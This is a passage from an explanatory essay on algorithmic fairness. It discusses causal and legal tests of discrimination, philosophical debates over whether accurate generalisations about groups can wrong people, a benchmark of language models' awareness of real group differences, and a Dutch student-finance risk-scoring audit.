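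The test is harder to apply to a person's sex or race. The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a smaller share of women than men to its graduate programmes, and statisticians have argued about the figures ever since. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) treats the figures as a sample from the joint distribution of sex, choice of department and admission. Statisticians can then test a definition of fairness as a hypothesis about the causes that link the three.

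An invented example shows why the choice of hypothesis matters. Suppose department A admits 60% of male and female applicants alike, and department B admits 20% of each. Of 100 men, 80 apply to A and 20 to B, so the university admits 48 + 4 = 52 of them. Of 100 women, 20 apply to A and 80 to B, so it admits 12 + 16 = 28.

Sex makes no difference within either department, so it has no direct effect on admission, but overall women are 24 percentage points less likely to get in. This gap might seem acceptable if women freely prefer department B. It could reflect an injustice if teachers steered them away from A, or if the university gave B few places because women wanted them. We can't tell from the admissions data which explanation is right.

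Some philosophers think causal tests rest on a mistaken view of what sex and race are. The encyclopedia describes an argument by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann about a program that predicts who will be a good programmer and favours people who studied mathematics. A causal test that holds the subject studied fixed might find that sex has no effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that if society steers men into mathematics and women away from it, then being likely to study mathematics is part of being a man in that society. Holding the subject fixed would therefore remove part of what the test is supposed to measure. Weinberger replies that researchers can keep the causal approach if they focus on the signals of sex or race. An experimenter could, for example, change only the name on an application.

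A pattern's causal effect on decisions is useful evidence of harm, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. A classifier that uses signs of heart failure to diagnose lung disease may be relying on relevant medical information. A demeaning search result can do harm even if it changes no one's decision.

### Asking the people affected

Meister and colleagues recommend that dataset makers decide which gender artefacts to allow in each context, and that they involve the communities the resulting systems will affect. These people may know things that are missing from the data. A bridegroom from Seoul, for instance, could say whether the photographs look like an ordinary wedding or like people in costume.

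This approach has two weaknesses. People in the same community may disagree, and someone then has to decide whose view counts. It is also hard to consult a group that nobody has identified, since the members of a cluster may never have met or thought of themselves as a group.

Meister and colleagues also suggest measuring a model's performance separately for each combination of gender and prominent artefact. If scenes correlate with gender, for example, a developer could check whether a scene classifier fails on images of women in stadiums. This would show where a correlation causes errors, but it requires gender labels.

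### When the generalisation is true

Some discovered patterns describe the world accurately, but beliefs based on them may still wrong people. In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* (2019), the philosopher Rima Basu considers someone who concludes from real statistics that a diner will tip badly because of the diner's race. She argues that this belief can wrong the diner even if the evidence supports it and the diner does tip badly. An unjust society can produce evidence for demeaning beliefs, so following the evidence is not always an adequate defence.

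Jessie Munton looks for the flaw in the reasoning instead. In *Beyond Accuracy*, also from 2019, she distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its projectability, meaning the range of new cases to which it applies. Someone can believe an accurate statistic and still be wrong about that range. This mistake is not in itself a moral one, and people can make it about turtles. About 75% of ImageNet's leatherback photographs may show a beach, but a diver who expected 75% of living leatherbacks to be on beaches would be badly wrong. The equivalent mistake about people is to treat a statistic that depends on current institutions as a fact about what a group is like.

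Critics doubt that beliefs can wrong people. David Enoch and Levi Spectre defend this position in *There Is No Such Thing as Doxastic Wrongdoing* ("doxastic" means relating to belief). Georgi Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, rejects the related view that a belief needs stronger evidence if it might wrong someone. She accepts that such beliefs can be morally troubling, but thinks we must judge them as part of the believer's wider understanding.

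The dispute matters less for a system that makes decisions, because both sides can agree that acting on a true generalisation may be wrong. Barocas and colleagues note that younger defendants are more likely to reoffend, yet judges are reluctant to give them longer sentences for that reason, because they regard young people as less blameworthy. The dispute matters more when a dataset contains a true generalisation but has not yet led to any decision. On Basu's view, someone who uses that generalisation to form a belief about a person may already have wronged that person, while her critics would look for the wrong in something other than the belief.

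Even for decisions, philosophers disagree about what fairness requires. According to the encyclopedia, some would forbid inferences from certain group memberships. Others would allow them if the decision-maker also uses more detailed information about the individual, or pays attention to the choices that distinguish that person from the group. Still others think equality sometimes requires ignoring real differences. For example, airport staff screen every passenger's bags, although some passengers are far less likely to carry anything forbidden.

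Grant describes another way that relying on accurate group statistics is unfair. Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts failure to repay a loan, so poor people who would repay have trouble showing that they would. They may have few of the other features, such as savings, that would distinguish them from their neighbours.

### When treating groups differently is correct

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that ignoring group differences altogether leads to mistakes, even if some true generalisations are unfair to use. The US military draft applies to men and not to women, so a chatbot that says otherwise is wrong. A synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Jewish candidates. A shop that bans headwear can refuse to let an interviewee wear a baseball cap, but US law may require it to accommodate a hijab.

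Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 earlier tests of fairness in language models and found that 32 of them rewarded a model for treating all groups the same. They then wrote eight tests of their own, each with 1,000 questions where the groups differ and 1,000 where they don't. On the first kind, let A be the number of times the model picks the correct group, B the number of times it picks the wrong group, and C the number of times it says there is no difference. On the second kind, let D and E be the number of times it wrongly picks one group or the other. The two scores are

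$$\text{difference awareness}=\frac{A}{A+B+C},\qquad \text{contextual awareness}=\frac{A}{A+D+E}$$

Suppose a model picks the correct group 700 times, picks the wrong one 100 times and answers "no difference" 200 times. On the other 1,000 questions, it wrongly picks a group 300 times. Its difference awareness and contextual awareness are both 700/1,000, or 0.7. Guessing would give a third on both scores. A model that always answered "no difference" would have a difference awareness of 0, although many older tests would rate it perfectly fair.

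The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two popular older tests but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Instructions to avoid bias lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. For instance, models that had correctly identified women as over-represented in an occupation changed their answer to say that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged models to identify differences led them to report differences where there were none.

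These models are now two years old. In the 2026 comparison of gender-bias tests described earlier, newer models nearly always gave a neutral answer when researchers asked directly about stereotypes. Those answers could reflect good judgement or the same reluctance to acknowledge differences, and the tests did not distinguish between the two.

Half of Wang and colleagues' tests depend on contested values. One is about whether more should be done to increase a group's representation in an occupation, and an opponent of affirmative action would mark the answers differently. The researchers acknowledge this and advise users to choose the tests that suit their purpose, and not to average them. The other four tests use factual questions, and the instructions to avoid bias mostly lowered scores on those too, so the main finding doesn't depend on accepting the researchers' values.

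Wang and colleagues also distinguish three kinds of test. Descriptive tests are about how the world is, normative tests are about how it should be, and correlation tests don't specify which. For example, a correlation test might compare how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". They consider such comparisons useful for finding things to investigate but too vague to score. Patterns from clustering and concept dictionaries have the same limitation. Nobody can say whether a link between women and handbags is an error without first deciding whether the dataset should describe the world as it is or as it should be.

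### The EU's test for indirect discrimination

Courts must decide when a neutral-looking pattern is unacceptable, so the law gives them a procedure. Holstege and colleagues summarise the European Union's two-stage test for indirect discrimination. The protected grounds include sex, ethnicity, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation.

A court first has to establish that an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disproportionate disadvantage. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice found indirect discrimination in a Spanish pension rule that disadvantaged part-time workers. Part-time workers are not a protected group, but more than 80% of those in Spain were women. An auditor reasons similarly about a cluster, first finding the people who do badly and then checking whether a protected group is over-represented among them.

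The organisation can then try to justify the practice, and it has to show three things:

1. The practice pursues a legitimate aim, such as preventing fraud.
2. The practice is suitable, meaning that it actually helps to achieve the aim.
3. The practice is necessary, meaning that no less harmful practice would achieve the aim as well.

Statistics can help with every stage except judging whether an aim is legitimate. Comparing outcomes can establish the disadvantage. Checking a random sample of cases can show whether a fraud score finds more fraud than chance. Comparing the score with other methods can show whether a less harmful one would work as well. Clustering helps mainly with the first stage, and only if someone can link the cluster to a protected group.

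Under this procedure, the same disparity can be lawful in one case and unlawful in another. Suppose two employers each use a strength test that rejects 60% of women and 30% of men. One is hiring firefighters, who may have to carry people out of buildings, and the other is hiring accountants. Only the firefighters' employer has much chance of showing that the test is suitable and necessary.

### Groups that the law doesn't name

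A cluster may not correspond to any protected group. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar, discusses this problem in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022). A program might sort people by which web browser they use or whether they own a dog, and treat some of these groups worse. Equality law wouldn't normally protect such a group, because the trait that defines it is not a protected characteristic and doesn't correlate with one.

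Wachter argues that these algorithmic groups deserve protection anyway. One common reason for protecting race is that people usually can't change it. In practice, they may be equally unable to leave an algorithmic group, because they don't know that it exists or how the program defines it. Wachter calls this artificial immutability. Existing law offers limited help. Holstege and colleagues note that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says in open-ended terms that everyone is equal before the law. But the anti-discrimination directives leave out even some characteristics that privacy law treats as sensitive, such as trade union membership.

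Protecting every such group would go too far, since any rule that distinguishes between people creates one. Creel and Hellman, whose argument the encyclopedia describes, imagine that a few people called Jamila in a lender's data happened to default, so the lender's program learns to reject anyone with that name. If the name has no connection with race or another sensitive trait, they argue, the arbitrary rule is not a moral concern in itself. It becomes one if every lender uses the same program, because new applicants called Jamila then can't borrow from any of them.

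If ten lenders each reject 30% of applicants for unrelated reasons, the chance that all ten reject the same person is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. If all ten use the same program, that chance is 30%. An auditor who finds a badly treated cluster with no obvious social meaning should therefore check how many other organisations use the same model or training data.

Creel and Hellman's criterion fits commercial lenders better than governments. If the only agency that pays a grant refuses a student, the student cannot apply elsewhere, even though no one else uses the agency's program.

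### Taking one cluster through the tests

The Dutch audit found a cluster of vocational students living near their parents. The student finance agency, DUO, had rated half of these students as high-risk, compared with about 20% of all students in the analysis. The cluster therefore departs from a statistical norm, but a more relevant norm is the share of these students who were actually misusing the grant. If that was also about half, the ratings were statistically unbiased by this standard. DUO had investigated too few students to determine that share.

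The harm was mainly allocative, because a high score made an investigation more likely. It was also partly representational, because students were treated as suspects. If DUO had used the same score to offer help with finding a room, students in the cluster would have been at an advantage.

Because the formula is public, the causal test is easy to run. For the 20-year-old in the earlier example, changing the education level from university to the lowest vocational level raises the rating from medium to high. Changing only the migration background has no effect. By the narrowest causal test, the score discriminated by education and not by migration background. As with the departments at Berkeley, this doesn't settle whether the score was fair, because migration background was related to the courses students took and how far away they lived.

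DUO could have defended distance as a relevant difference, because someone whose parents live nearby can more easily claim to have moved out while still living at home. But even if that is generally true, it is weak evidence about an individual student, and a student who had really moved a few streets away would have had trouble proving it from the three facts in the formula. Students could have told DUO why people make such moves, perhaps to escape a crowded flat or stay close to a sick parent.

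The legal test gives a clearer answer. Students with a non-European migration background made up a much larger share of this cluster than of the other two, which suggests that the process disadvantaged a protected group. Preventing misuse of public money is a legitimate aim, but the defence fails at suitability because the education minister admitted that the process had no sound basis. There is then no need to ask whether random checks would have achieved this aim with less harm.

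If students with a migration background had been spread evenly across the three clusters, the legal result could have been different. The agency would still have sent inspectors to vocational students' homes because of a score with no sound basis, but discrimination law does not protect "vocational students living near their parents" as a group. The students would have had to rely on other rules, such as a public authority's general duty to give good reasons for its actions.
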